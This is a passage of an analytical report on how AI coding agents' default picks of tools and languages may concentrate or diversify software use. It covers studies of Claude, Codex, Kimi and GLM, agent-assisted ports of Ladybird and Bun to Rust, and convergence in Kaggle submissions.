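### Drizzle and Prisma

Claude Code's switch from the database tool Prisma (released in 2019) to Drizzle (2022) is the clearest case of a newer tool beating an incumbent. The table shows how many times each model picked each tool in one web project. The counts for the first three models are calculated from the published percentages and totals. The Fable results come from Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, which repeated the study in July 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

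| Model | Training data ends | Prisma | Drizzle | Sum of squared shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | August 2025 | 11 | 3 | 0.66 |
| Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 6 | 9 | 0.52 |
| Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0 | 15 | 1.00 |
| Fable 5 | January 2026 | 1 | 13 | 0.87 |

In February, Ong and Vikati attributed the change to more recent training data. But according to the July report, the first three models share a cutoff, so newer data cannot explain why Prisma fell from 11 picks to none. Opus 4.8, which has the same cutoff as Fable, still picked Prisma on some prompts. The cause may instead be how Anthropic weighted the data or later stages of training.

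In the model of a growing lead, this preference looks more like a large merit advantage for the newer tool than a high g, whether or not Drizzle is actually better. Such a preference could help a small technology overtake a large one without necessarily producing more variety. Opus 4.6's picks were more concentrated than Sonnet 4.5's, but on a different tool.

Some models also passed over other established tools in favor of ones already in the project. For background jobs in a Python project, Sonnet 4.5 always picked Celery, a separate system released in 2009. Opus 4.6 never picked it, and most often used a simpler feature built into the web framework FastAPI.

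### How the starting stack decides later picks

In the July study, Fable's top pick changed with the project's stack in 13 of the 20 categories. Some of these changes were unavoidable, because a JavaScript testing tool cannot test a Python program. The results for hosting, email and file storage are more informative, because the main services work with all three kinds of project.

| Job | Next.js website | Python service | React app without its own server |
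|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Vercel, 100% | Docker, 43% | Vercel, 47% |
| Sending email | Resend, 86% | Custom code, 60% | Resend, 47% |
| Storing files | Cloudflare R2, 40% | AWS S3, 69% | Supabase Storage, 33% |

The framework a project starts with can lead to several other choices, leaving a developer with a set of services she would have had no opinion about. If Fable starts a beginner's website in Next.js, which the hosting company Vercel makes, it will host the site on Vercel. Vercel's servers cannot keep open the kind of connection that ordinary email software needs, so Fable usually adds Resend, an email service. In a Python project, Fable more often writes its own email code.

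This makes framework defaults even more influential than they were with TypeScript. It also means that a single ranking of the tools an agent chooses most often depends on which projects the researchers included. The February study had three JavaScript or TypeScript projects and one in Python, which helps explain why so many of the most-chosen tools overall are JavaScript tools.

### Agents from other companies

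*What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) compares two agents, Codex running GPT-5.3 and Claude Code running Opus 4.6, on 60 open-ended prompts in five projects. The agents had the same top choice in seven of twelve categories. In six of those, the choice was custom code, and in the seventh, it was Grafana, for collecting logs. For running small programs close to users, Codex picked Cloudflare Workers 49% of the time and Claude Code picked it 9% of the time.

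Custom code made up 28% of Codex's picks and 33% of Claude Code's. These shares are not comparable with the 12% in the February study, because the categories differ and Ong counted an answer as custom whenever the agent wrote working code, even if it also recommended a product.

In July, *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 5 with models from two Beijing companies, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). Developers outside China use these models too. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor based its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi and that the crypto company Coinbase has moved more of its employees to Kimi and GLM to save money.

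Each model answered 60 questions in English and the same 60 in Chinese. In English, any two models gave the same top pick on 59% to 63% of questions, almost as often as GLM repeated its own pick when asked the same question twice (65%). All three models always picked Stripe for payments and most often picked Vercel for hosting. Western products made up about 96% of the picks.

When prompts were in Chinese, the share of answers that included a vendor focused on the Chinese market rose from 1% to 32.5% for Kimi, from 2.7% to 49.3% for GLM and from 1% to 23.9% for Claude. For text messages, Kimi and GLM switched from Twilio to Alibaba's service. Many answers gave separate advice for users inside and outside China, where some Western services are hard to reach or pay for. The models used the language as a clue to users' location, although all the requests came from US addresses. Shared defaults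 may therefore concentrate use on the same services within a market without making one service dominant worldwide.

Each model in the comparison ran in its own company's agent, so the differences may come from the agents' hidden instructions as well as from the models.

### Custom code instead of libraries

Newer Claude models more often write their own code instead of choosing an existing tool. When Amplifying gave five models the same prompts, custom code rose from 11% of picks with Sonnet 4.5 to 13.7% with Opus 4.6, 20.5% with Opus 4.8 and 21.4% with Fable 5. For caching (keeping copies of data so a program can fetch them faster), the share rose from 0% to 57%. Sonnet 4.5 tended to install Redis, a separate data store. Fable more often wrote a short cache that kept its data in the program's own memory, which is enough for a small application on one server.

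*Software Supply Chains are Dead* (2026) describes a case from ordinary work in which engineers needed to convert mathematical formulas from a web format to the one Microsoft Office uses. They looked at open-source converters and commercial products, then asked Claude to write a converter instead. In an hour, Claude produced 1,400 lines of code and 1,500 lines of tests, and the converter passed the engineers' checks on the first try. The job was well suited to this approach because the engineers could state exactly what the code should do and test it against Microsoft's own software.

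Small, single-purpose libraries have the most to lose, because their main attraction was saving someone a day of work that an agent can now do in minutes. A payment service is much harder to replace because it needs agreements with banks as well as code. In Fable's picks, Stripe and GitHub Actions rose to 100% of their categories, while custom code spread in caching and web forms. Small libraries could therefore lose users to custom code rather than to rival libraries, and comparing libraries' market shares would not reveal this.

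The feedback loop could then reduce the use of libraries in general. Each time someone publishes a hand-written cache or converter instead of using a package, the next model has one more example of writing the feature from scratch and one fewer of importing it. It is unknown whether this happens at a noticeable scale.

However, custom builds are less of a threat to existing tools than they sound. When Claude Code wrote its own login system for the Python project, it avoided a hosted login service but still used two small libraries, passlib for passwords and python-jose for access tokens. Many custom features are also meant to be temporary. In 53 of its 163 custom builds, Fable named a product in the code or summary that could replace the feature later, and it named Redis for all 16 custom caches. Nobody has followed such projects to see how many switch.

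Agents also duplicate code inside projects. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, gave agents 75 tasks of five successive requests each in mature Python projects. The best solution to each request used functions already in the project. On the first request, agents read 83.6% of the relevant existing code, but by the fifth they read only 35.4%. By then, half of the tasks contained a rewritten copy of something the project already had, although the agents' programs passed almost as many tests as before.

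Failure to find existing code only partly explains why agents duplicate it. Agents read nearly all of their own earlier functions but used only 69.1% of the relevant ones on the fifth request. If one copy has a bug, someone has to find and fix the others too. Custom code that replaces a library creates the same problem, but the copies are spread over thousands of projects that nobody can update together. However, custom code reduces the risk that a flaw in one popular library will affect all of those projects at once, unless the model makes the same mistake every time it writes the feature.

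Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark that would reward agents for using what a project already contains. In one example task, an agent has to fix a program that misreads dates. It passes only if it uses a date library already in the project, and fails if it adds another library or writes its own date parser.

### How tool makers court agents

Tool makers have started to write for agents as well as people. The simplest step is to publish documentation as plain text, without the menus and scripts of a web page. Amplifying publishes a plain-text guide that lists its studies and tells agents to fetch only the relevant ones. Cloudflare offers a public checker that scores how ready a website is for agents, according to wal.sh's *Cloudflare Agents Week 2026*. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined how nine coding agents request documentation pages.

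A "skill" is an installable folder of instructions and reference files that an agent can load for a certain type of task. Moltchat Agent Commons' *cloudflare-deploy skill (openai/skills)* reproduces one from OpenAI's collection. It has decision trees for needs such as running code, storing data and adding security, followed by an index of products. An agent that follows it goes from the developer's need to a Cloudflare product without comparing other companies' products.

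Some preferences are built into the agent's own software. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code (Axios, *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026). Ong and Vikati found more than 120 companies named in the code (*Every Vendor and Tool We Found Hardcoded in Claude Code*). One file lists 89 documentation sites that Anthropic pre-approved for the agent to read. Another contains display rules for 37 connectors to outside services. Being on these lists makes a product easier for Claude Code to use, but Ong and Vikati did not test whether it makes Claude Code choose the product more often.

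There is little evidence that any of these efforts work. Good examples can raise a model's skill with a little-known library, but Claude Code could discuss Redux and still never picked it. Account registration may be a more important obstacle. In one of Amplifying's tests, Fable wrote its own login system and explained that the hosted service Supabase needed an account and keys that only the user could create. Agents might choose a company's service in such cases if they could open a trial account themselves. The registration requirement is only the model's stated reason, though, and testing it would require removing that step and seeing whether the picks changed.

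Tool makers can now check more often where their products stand in models' recommendations. Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026) scores the products that models recommend and tests the same need with several wordings to see whether the answer changes. Latent Space warns that the scores are not market shares.

### AI companies that buy tool makers

AI companies have also bought some of the tools their agents choose between. Anthropic acquired Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, in December 2025 and described it as infrastructure for Claude Code, according to LogRocket. OpenAI bought Statsig, which provides tools for feature flags and experiments, for $1.1 billion, according to Amplifying. In March 2026, OpenAI announced plans to buy Astral, whose Python tools include Ruff, which checks and formats code, and uv, which installs packages.

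Ong's comparison of the two agents covered Bun and Statsig. For *The Tools OpenAI Agreed to Buy*, Ong and Vikati (2026) collected 630 more responses from the same agents to 35 prompts about Python tools.

| Tool | Buyer | Picks by the buyer's agent | Picks by the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Anthropic | 63% | 13% |
| Statsig | OpenAI | 27% | 0% |
| Ruff | OpenAI (announced) | 45% | 49% |
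| uv | OpenAI (announced) | 28% | 28% |

Ong says the results for Bun and Statsig do not prove that either company steers its agent, though they look like favoritism. The Bun figures rest on 30 responses from each agent. Opus 4.6's training data ends four months before Anthropic bought Bun, so news of the purchase cannot have caused the preference. Later training or Claude Code's instructions could have. Anthropic may have bought Bun for the same reasons the model picked it. Opus 4.6 also favored newer tools in categories where Anthropic had no stake.

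The conflict of interest is more direct when a developer asks which company's language model to build into an app. In the comparison with the Chinese models, Claude Code recommended Anthropic in all 60 answers. Kimi and GLM never made their own companies the top pick in English, but about half of their Chinese answers included those companies among the main recommendations.

Codex and Claude Code picked Ruff and uv at nearly equal rates when OpenAI announced it was buying Astral, so the Astral figures are useful mainly as a baseline. If Codex's rate rises over the next few models and Claude Code's does not, ownership will be a likely cause. OpenAI said it would keep supporting Astral's open-source tools after the purchase. It also said Codex had more than two million weekly users, so even a small change in Codex's defaults would affect many projects.

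### From picks to adoption

None of these studies shows that agents' picks have changed a tool's share of actual use. Amplifying used test projects that the researchers reset after every prompt, and it states in its February report that the picks are not market adoption data. Twist and Zhang's study is closer to evidence of actual use because it covers real pull requests. Maintainers merged 57% of the pull requests in which Twist and Zhang found a new dependency, compared with 73% of all agents' pull requests, but the study did not check whether those dependencies were still in the projects months later.

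Drizzle was among the ten outside libraries that agents imported most often in TypeScript, appearing in 97 pull requests. Most of those projects may have used Drizzle before an agent worked on them, and a few busy projects could account for much of the total. Malo and colleagues tracked new packages and downloads only for whole registries, so their figures do not show whether the tools that agents favor gained users from the others. Automated systems also download the same package repeatedly, so a rise in one tool's downloads need not mean more users.

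Researchers could use the change from Prisma to Drizzle to test whether the agent's picks affect adoption. Claude Code often adds its name to its commits, so they could find new web projects that it helped to start before and after Opus 4.6 came out, and compare them with projects started with Codex or without an agent over the same months. If the picks do affect adoption, Drizzle's share should rise faster in the Claude Code projects than in the others, and those projects should still include it six months later. If its share rose equally in all three groups, Opus 4.6 would have followed a change that developers were already making.

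## Claude Code users and the number of languages they work in

Default picks could lead many developers to the same few tools, but an agent can also help developers work in languages they have never learned. If enough of them take up different languages, use will spread over more languages. Quispe and Xu (2026) looked for this effect in the public work of 5,346 GitHub developers from January 2024 to April 2026. All of them started using Claude Code during that period. The number of languages they worked in jumped in the month they started, then fell back over the following months.

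Quispe and Xu have ties to GitHub and Microsoft. Both companies profit from the idea that agents make developers more versatile, although this study is about a competitor's agent.

### Entry thresholds

Quispe and Xu start from a model in which each project idea needs a particular language. A developer goes ahead with a project if it is worth more to her than the effort and risk of doing it. Her entry threshold for a language is the lowest project value at which she would go ahead, and it is much higher for languages she doesn't know.

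Suppose a Python programmer measures the value of a program in hours of her own time. A small Rust program would take her 25 hours to write alone, because she would have to learn Rust first. With an agent it would take her 7 hours, which she would spend describing the program and checking the result. She would write a program worth 30 hours to her either way, and would not write one worth 5. She would write one worth 10 only with the agent. The paper calls the range from 7 to 25 hours the activation band. If 60% of her Rust ideas are worth at least 7 hours and 20% are worth at least 25, then 40% fall in the band, and the agent makes those newly feasible.

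Chat assistants don't have this effect in the model. They lower the threshold by γs − r, where s is the developer's existing skill in the language, γ is how much the assistant adds to each unit of skill, and r is the cost of using it. In an unfamiliar language s is close to zero, so γs is less than r. An agent places and runs the code itself, so its value depends on the developer's general ability to specify and check work. The assumption that chat gives no useful help with an unfamiliar language is probably too strong, since anyone can paste a short script from a chat window and run it.

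The model also cannot produce the loop, because it treats every language separately. In the model, an agent only adds options, so a developer can only gain languages or keep the ones she has. But the developer of the chat server was choosing between Rust and JavaScript for the same program. If an agent makes JavaScript easier for her to use, she may drop Rust, which the model cannot represent. The model's predictions about specialists also assume that an agent makes all unfamiliar languages equally accessible, whereas tests of skill found large differences between rare and common languages.

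### The comparison with later adopters

Quispe and Xu counted a developer as having adopted Claude Code from their first commit with a line crediting Claude as co-author. In their sample, 2,813 people adopted it between April and September 2025, and 2,533 between October 2025 and January 2026. They removed anyone who had visibly used another company's agent first.

Later adopters served as the comparison group until they adopted. They are a better comparison than people who never use agents, who may differ from adopters in many other ways. For example, if June adopters went from 1.0 languages on average in April to 3.6 in June, while people who had not yet adopted went from 1.0 to 1.1, the estimated effect for June would be 2.6 minus 0.1, or 2.5 languages. The study makes this comparison for each month's adopters and averages the results.

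| Measure, per developer and month | Average before | Adoption month | One month later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages used | 0.90 | +2.53 | +1.23 | +0.69 |
| Languages used for the first time | 0.31 | +1.19 | +0.13 | −0.02 |
| Languages used, leaving out commits that credit Claude | 0.90 | +1.66 | +0.68 | +0.28 |
| Commits | 10.7 | +35.1 | +21.0 | +12.1 |

First uses of a language were bound to fall back, because a language can be new to a developer only once. The estimated effect on the number of languages in use faded more slowly and was heading towards zero by the second half of the first year. The later estimates are weak because the comparison group shrinks as its members adopt Claude Code. The estimates cover 680 developers five months after adoption, but only 37 after seven months.

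The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel paths without Claude Code, and they did follow parallel paths up to two months before adoption. Quispe and Xu also gave everyone a false adoption date a year before the real one and found an effect of 0.003 languages.

### How much of the jump is breadth

The average of 0.90 languages a month is low because these developers published no code in most months. They used a programming language in only about 31% of months, and in those months they used 2.9 on average. The adoption month, by definition, contains at least one commit. If everyone had worked in their usual 2.9 languages that month, the average would have risen by 2.0, which is most of the 2.53 increase. The test with false dates would not reveal this problem, because those months don't necessarily contain a commit.

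The study limits this problem by also looking at the 1,425 people who had been active in at least half of the months before adoption. Their rise was still 2.09 languages. Someone who was active exactly half the time and used 2.9 languages when active would show a rise of 1.45 just from being certain to be active, even if the 2.9 stayed the same. That leaves about 0.6, so the number of languages people used probably did rise, but by much less than the main figure suggests.

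After the adoption month, people published more commits and worked in more languages overall, but individual commits were no more varied than before. Quispe and Xu accept that the larger volume of work explains the increase in languages.

The size of the effect also depends on what counts as using a language. An earlier version of the paper counted only the main language of each repository and found a rise of 0.83 from a base of about 0.6. The later version counts the languages of all 57 million files that the developers changed. If an agent builds a TypeScript website and adds a Bash script to start it, the later method counts two languages and the earlier one counts only TypeScript. The extra languages usually accounted for more than a stray file, though. The paper uses Shannon entropy to measure how evenly a developer's changed files are spread over languages. Entropy is 0 for a single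 language and 0.69 for an even split between two, and it rose by 0.38 from a base of 0.15.

The agent's own output does not explain the whole rise either. About two thirds of it remained when Quispe and Xu dropped every commit that credited Claude, perhaps because people were editing and extending code that the agent had started. Some of the remaining commits may contain AI-written code, since users can remove the credit line. In a separate check, they removed the languages in each person's first Claude commit. The rise in languages was then 1.58, and the rise in first uses was 0.81.

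### Specialists and newcomers

The model predicts that people who know few languages will gain the most, because they have the most left to try. To test this, Quispe and Xu split the developers in half by how many commits they had made before adoption, then split each half by how many languages they had used. In the busier half, developers with few languages started using 0.98 new ones in the adoption month, compared with 0.30 for those with many. In the less busy half, the figures were 2.39 and 1.02.

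The "specialists" in the less busy half averaged 0.07 languages a month before adoption. With so little public history, almost any language they used afterward would look new, even if they had already used it for years in private projects. The comparison among busier developers is therefore more informative.

Even that comparison has another explanation. If everyone who installs Claude Code started a project in TypeScript, Python and Bash, a developer who had used only Python would gain two languages, and one who already used all three would gain none. Specialists would gain most, as the model predicts, but everyone would be moving to the same three languages.

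### Why people install the agent

The main limit of the study, as Quispe and Xu acknowledge, is that people choose when to start using Claude Code, and they may do so because they are about to work in a new language. For example, a Java developer who takes a job at a company that uses Go might install the agent because she doesn't know Go. Her language count and her use of Claude Code would rise in the same month, but the new job would have caused both.

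The timing fits this explanation. The largest effect came in the adoption month, and developers were already using 0.37 more languages in the month before. That early rise could also mean people tried the agent privately before their first public commit with it. Quispe and Xu argue that a single new project would not explain why the total number of languages each person had ever used kept growing afterwards. But early adopters' totals were growing faster than later adopters' before any of them adopted, so the continued growth is weak support for their argument.

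The paper therefore describes its estimates as associations. Claude Code may have mattered even for the Java developer if she would have turned down the job without it. To find out, researchers would need a natural experiment, such as a free version that reached some regions before others.

### Broader developers and narrower software

Even if the whole effect is real, it would not show that software as a whole is becoming more diverse. Suppose ten developers do equal amounts of work, each in a different language, and one of them uses TypeScript. Every language has a 10% share, and the sum of squared shares, a measure of concentration, is 0.10. If the other nine developers each move half their work to TypeScript, each of them uses two languages instead of one. But TypeScript's share rises to 55%, the other nine languages fall to 5% each, and the sum of squared shares rises to 0.55² + 9 ×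 0.05², or 0.325.

The table compares this with two other ways in which the same people could become broader.

| What happens | Languages per developer | TypeScript's share | Sum of squared shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Nine move half their work to TypeScript | 1.9 | 55% | 0.325 |
| Nine keep their old work and add as much again in TypeScript | 1.9 | 53% | 0.302 |
| All ten move half their work to the next person's language | 2.0 | 10% | 0.10 |

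The third row may be closest to what the study observed, because people's commits rose sharply after they adopted Claude Code. Concentration rises almost as much in this row as in the second, but nobody writes less in the smaller languages. This difference matters for a later model, because the smaller languages still supply as much new code to learn from as before. The gap between the model's skill in those languages and in TypeScript therefore need not grow much if skill levels off.

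Which row applies depends on which languages people add, and a count of languages per person doesn't show that. Adding up all the changed files in Quispe and Xu's records by language, before and after adoption, would show whether the group's combined work became more or less concentrated in a few languages.

The closest available evidence is *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), which compares the languages of newer and older projects. The language shares add up to more than 100% because a project can use several languages.

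| Language | Newer projects | Older projects |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 30.7% | 21.4% |
| Python | 20.3% | 14.1% |
| Shell | 18.3% | 8.2% |
| JavaScript | 17.6% | 13.2% |
| Rust | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| C++ | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Ruby | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Java | 0.7% | 3.1% |

If developers add languages in these proportions, many of them will add the same ones. Across the study's 24 entries, the sum of squared shares, which is higher when use is more concentrated, is 0.117 for the newer projects and 0.097 for the older ones. But Shell and Rust gained proportionally more than TypeScript and Python, so a simple pull towards the most popular languages doesn't fit the data. Even without agents, new projects would have differed from old ones, as TypeScript's long rise on GitHub shows, so the comparison is weak evidence that agents caused the difference.

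### Moving a whole program to another language

Agents can also port existing software, rewriting it in another language without changing its behavior. Large ports used to take years, which is one reason an early choice of language was so hard to undo.

Ladybird is an open-source web browser written mostly in C++, a language in which small mistakes in handling memory can crash a program or let attackers in. Its founder, Andreas Kling, wanted a safer language. He rejected Rust in 2024 because it was a poor fit for the browser's deep hierarchies of objects, and the project tried Swift instead. Swift did not work well enough with the existing C++ code and had limited support outside Apple's systems. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes how he then used Claude Code and Codex to move part of the browser's JavaScript engine to Rust. This part turns a web page's JavaScript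 into bytecode, the compact instructions that the engine runs.

The port came to about 25,000 lines of Rust and took two weeks. Kling estimates that porting it by hand would have taken him several months. He decided what to port, the order to port it in and what the result should look like, and he guided the agents with hundreds of small prompts. Afterwards he asked different models to look for mistakes in the code.

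Kling required the Rust version to produce exactly the same bytecode as the C++ version. It did so on 52,898 tests from test262, a standard test suite for JavaScript, and on 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. He also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output. This is a strict check because the old version's output serves as the correct answer for any page he visits. As a result, the new code still looks like C++, and he has put off cleaning it up until the project can retire the old version. By the end of February, Ladybird had removed all its Swift code and turned the Rust version on by default (Ladybird, 2026).

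Bun, the JavaScript runtime that Anthropic bought, went through a much larger port in May, from Zig to Rust. Its 535,496 lines of Zig had recurring memory leaks and crashes, as Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Zig requires programmers to release memory themselves, while Rust releases it automatically and rejects many related mistakes at compile time. Sumner, who founded Bun and now works at Anthropic, ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy translated a file, two others checked the translation for faults, and a fourth corrected them.

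The first complete translation of Bun into Rust took about two days, but none of it compiled, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Most of the 11-day rewrite went into fixing compiler errors and failed tests. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against the new version, and on Linux they made 1.39 million separate checks.

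All the tests passed, but users still ran into 19 new bugs, which the team has since fixed. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, a function call inside an assertion (a check that some condition holds) always runs. The Rust version used a type of assertion that the compiler leaves out of the finished program, along with the function call inside it, so live reloading stopped working in some React projects.

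In a guide that also promotes its products, Anthropic reports that its developers ported ten code packages in one month. In one port, Mike Krieger moved an internal tool from Python to TypeScript. The table shows it alongside the other two.

| Program | From and to | Size | Time | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of Ladybird's JavaScript engine | C++ to Rust | 25,000 lines of Rust | Two weeks | Identical bytecode in 65,359 tests |
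| Bun | Zig to Rust | 535,496 lines of Zig | 11 days | The existing test suite |
| Anthropic's internal tool | Python to TypeScript | 165,000 lines of TypeScript | A weekend | Seven tasks run in both versions |

Krieger had no test suite to reuse, so he had Claude write a script that ran both versions on the seven tasks and compared the results. Claude then designed more tests and spent four nights running them and fixing what failed.

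Companies chose to publish these successes, and Anthropic sells the model that did most of the porting. Nobody has published a comparable count of abandoned ports. Still, Bun's code is public, and Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, so the port produced working software.

### Does cheap translation weaken lock-in?

Sumner writes that until very recently, choosing a language was a "one-way decision" for a project like Bun. After Bun was ported to Rust, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Willison quotes, argued that it could now move to almost any language in a week or two, and so could easily leave Rust too.

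This is true only of projects that can check the result. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes the difficulty of checking a service that customers use all day. Claude wrote a first version of the main part in about a week, but customers' programs often depend on quirks that no test covers, so the team had to use the old Python service as the standard and track down every difference between it and the new version. A company with few tests and no way to run both versions side by side would still find it hard to leave its language, and a volunteer project may not have $165,000 to spend.

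Easier porting also doesn't remove the advantages of a large ecosystem. In the model of a growing lead, half of all projects made a new choice in each round. If easy translation lets every project choose again in each round, then with g = 2 a leader that starts at 60% reaches 96% after three rounds, compared with 78% before. Whether a lead grows depends on g and relative merit, not on how often people choose, so if popularity attracts people strongly, easier porting only brings them to the leader sooner.

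However, translation could lower g itself. The need to extend existing code was among the five strongest influences on language choice in Meyerovich and Rabkin's survey, and it matters less if an agent can translate that code. The available libraries and the languages developers already know would still matter. Kling cited Rust's mature ecosystem as a reason for choosing it, and said that many of Ladybird's contributors already knew the language and that Firefox and Chromium had begun using it.

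The languages that companies have moved to so far suggest that a language's merits also matter. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) reports that GitHub moved the program that runs its Copilot agent to 800,000 lines of Rust. The old version was in TypeScript (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*), a language whose rise GitHub had credited partly to AI. Anthropic moved its Messages API from Python to Rust because Rust needs far less computing power for each request. The older models that Twist and colleagues tested never picked Rust by default for demanding projects, but in these migrations people specified the language and the agents made the move practical.

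People can also be more willing to standardize when they know they can move back. Willison recounts a conversation with someone whose company had used agents to rewrite its separate iPhone and Android apps as one app in React Native, a framework that works on both kinds of phone. Agents should also have made two apps easier to maintain, but the company chose one because React Native now did everything it needed, and because it could port the app back if the decision turned out to be wrong. This is a secondhand account of a single company, but it shows how easy translation can reduce the number of technologies in use.

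Porting could hurt small languages most. None of these ports went to a new or little-used language, and Zig lost one of its best-known projects. Bun's Rust version now has about 780,000 lines of public code for later models to learn from, while its Zig code has stopped growing. Anthropic's guide lists a shrinking ecosystem among the reasons to port a program. Companies that could not afford to leave a declining language used to have to keep paying people to maintain its libraries. If they can now leave in two weeks, the language may decline faster.

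## Kaggle submissions and whether code is becoming more alike

Finished programs could become more alike even if every language and library kept its present share of use. Two people who both write Python with pandas can produce quite different programs, but if they take their code from the same assistant, they may end up with the same variable names, order of steps and perhaps even method. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, looked for this kind of similarity in 61,565 public Python submissions to 285 Kaggle contests between 2019 and mid-2026.

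Kaggle is a site where people compete to write the program that makes the best predictions from a dataset, for example which disease a photographed leaf has. Everyone in a contest works on the same task, so their programs can be compared directly, unlike programs on GitHub, which often differ because they do different jobs.

### The seed value 42

Machine-learning programs use random numbers, for instance to decide which rows of data to train on. Programmers give the random number generator a number, called a seed, so that the program draws the same numbers each time it runs. Almost any whole number will work, but programmers have long favored 42 as a joke, because it is the answer to the ultimate question of life in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

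About 41% of the submissions set a random seed. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, roughly 42% of seeded submissions used 42 as a seed at least once. By May 2026, 91.9% did.

The paper's text gives the growth after ChatGPT as 0.92 percentage points a month, about three times the earlier rate of 0.31. Its regression table implies about 1.23 points a month, almost four times the earlier rate, because the 0.918 in the table is the increase in monthly growth and has to be added to the earlier 0.315. The end point supports the higher figure. Three and a half years at that rate would take the share to about 94%, close to the observed figure, while 0.92 points a month would take it only to 81%. On the old trend it would have reached about 56%.

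The model of a growing lead assumes that the options have equal merit, which is a strong assumption but nearly true of random seeds. No seed is better in general, so merit can't explain the rise of 42. Copying between people might explain some of the rise, since contestants read each other's published code and the share using 42 was already growing before ChatGPT.

To link the rise to AI more directly, Burtch trained a classifier to recognize code comments (notes for human readers) written by a language model. After adjusting for differences between contestants and between contests, submissions with the classifier's highest possible score were 12.5 percentage points more likely to use 42 than those with the lowest, a modest difference compared with the rise of about 50 points. But the classifier flagged only about 17% of submissions in mid-2026, and it probably misses many from people who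 use an assistant and then delete or rewrite its comments.

The habit of using 42 as the random seed has spread beyond contests. In a sample of machine-learning projects on GitHub, the share of seeded files that use 42 passed 70% in early 2026. Later models can train on this code, in which other seeds are increasingly rare, but Burtch did not test whether newer models pick 42 more often than older ones.

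### Measuring wording and approach

A shared random seed is weak evidence that two people solve problems the same way, because programs can have similar wording but different approaches. For example, two contestants predicting house prices might both call their data "train_df", while one trains a neural network and the other fits a straight line. They might also use the same method but word their programs differently, with one calling the data "train_df" and the other calling it "houses".

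Burtch measured wording with a standard technique called TF-IDF, counting the words and symbols in each program, singly and in neighboring pairs, and giving more weight to those that few submissions contain. To measure approach, Burtch used a model from Voyage AI that turns a program into a list of 1,024 numbers. Voyage AI trained the model to search for code by what the code does, so programs that do similar things get similar lists. Both measures give a distance between two programs, which is 0 if their lists of numbers are proportional and larger the less they have in common.

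To check that the measures separate method from naming style, Burtch wrote 25 test programs that paired each of five machine-learning methods with each of five naming styles and were otherwise identical.

| Pair of test programs | Distance in wording | Distance in approach |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Different methods, same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Each measure responded mainly to what it was meant to capture. Real submissions are messier because they often combine several methods and prepare the data in different ways. In contests where the submissions were more alike in wording, they also tended to be more alike in approach, with a correlation of 0.63.

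For the main comparison, Burtch removed comments and replaced every seed with the same placeholder, so the spread of 42 as a seed could not produce the result. The comparison used each contestant's last public submission before the deadline in each contest and excluded declared copies of other people's programs. Burtch measured the average distance between submissions and also estimated how many independent directions they varied in. There would be one direction if all the submissions to a contest differed only in how closely they resembled one particular program.

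The table shows the values that the paper's regressions imply at ChatGPT's release and three and a half years later.

| Measure | November 2022 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance in wording | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Average distance in approach | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Independent directions in wording | 32.7 | 28.1 |
| Independent directions in approach | 24.2 | 25.9 |

Wording grew more alike on both measures, average distance and number of directions, while approach showed no significant change on either. After ChatGPT's release, the trend in average distance fell by 0.0017 a month for wording and 0.0007 a month for approach. The 95% confidence interval for approach extends to a fall of 0.0021, so approach could have converged as fast as wording without the study detecting it. The difference is clearer for the number of directions, where the intervals for wording and approach do not overlap.

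Another result suggests that approach is at least slightly affected. In contests where the share of submissions with AI-written comments was ten percentage points higher, the average distance was 0.017 lower in wording and 0.009 lower in approach. Both differences were statistically significant, but the number of directions in approach did not differ significantly.

Among people who had already competed before ChatGPT, the average distance in wording fell by 0.032, so an influx of beginners who rely on AI does not explain the whole change. This drop is less than half the overall one, so newcomers may account for some of the rest. The distance in approach barely changed among the earlier competitors.

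### Which parts of the code converged

Burtch also split the code into its components. Variable names, function calls, library names and the names of function arguments converged, but numbers and text strings did not. Among function calls, all of the convergence came from routine tasks such as loading, rearranging and plotting data, while calls to machine-learning methods showed no significant change. Convergence was strongest among submissions that were already conventional, and the most unusual ones stayed about as unusual as before.

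The result for libraries matters most for the loop. The paper's discussion focuses on variable names and routine functions, but its appendix shows that library names converged slightly faster than any other component. Contestants in the same contest increasingly import the same libraries, as we would expect if the libraries that models pick by default end up in finished work. The appendix does not list which libraries gained, so contestants may have dropped newer libraries for pandas and NumPy, or they may all have moved to something new.

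Burtch suggests that people specify the choices they care about and leave the rest to the model. A contestant might ask an assistant to train a neural network on the contest data and plot the errors, leaving it to choose the variable names, the plotting code and the seed. Another contestant asks for a set of decision trees and gets the same variable names, plotting code and seed, 42. Their code becomes more alike in wording, but their methods still differ. This explanation fits the pattern in the components well, but it remains an inference because Burtch had no access to the prompts.

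### When people leave the approach to the model

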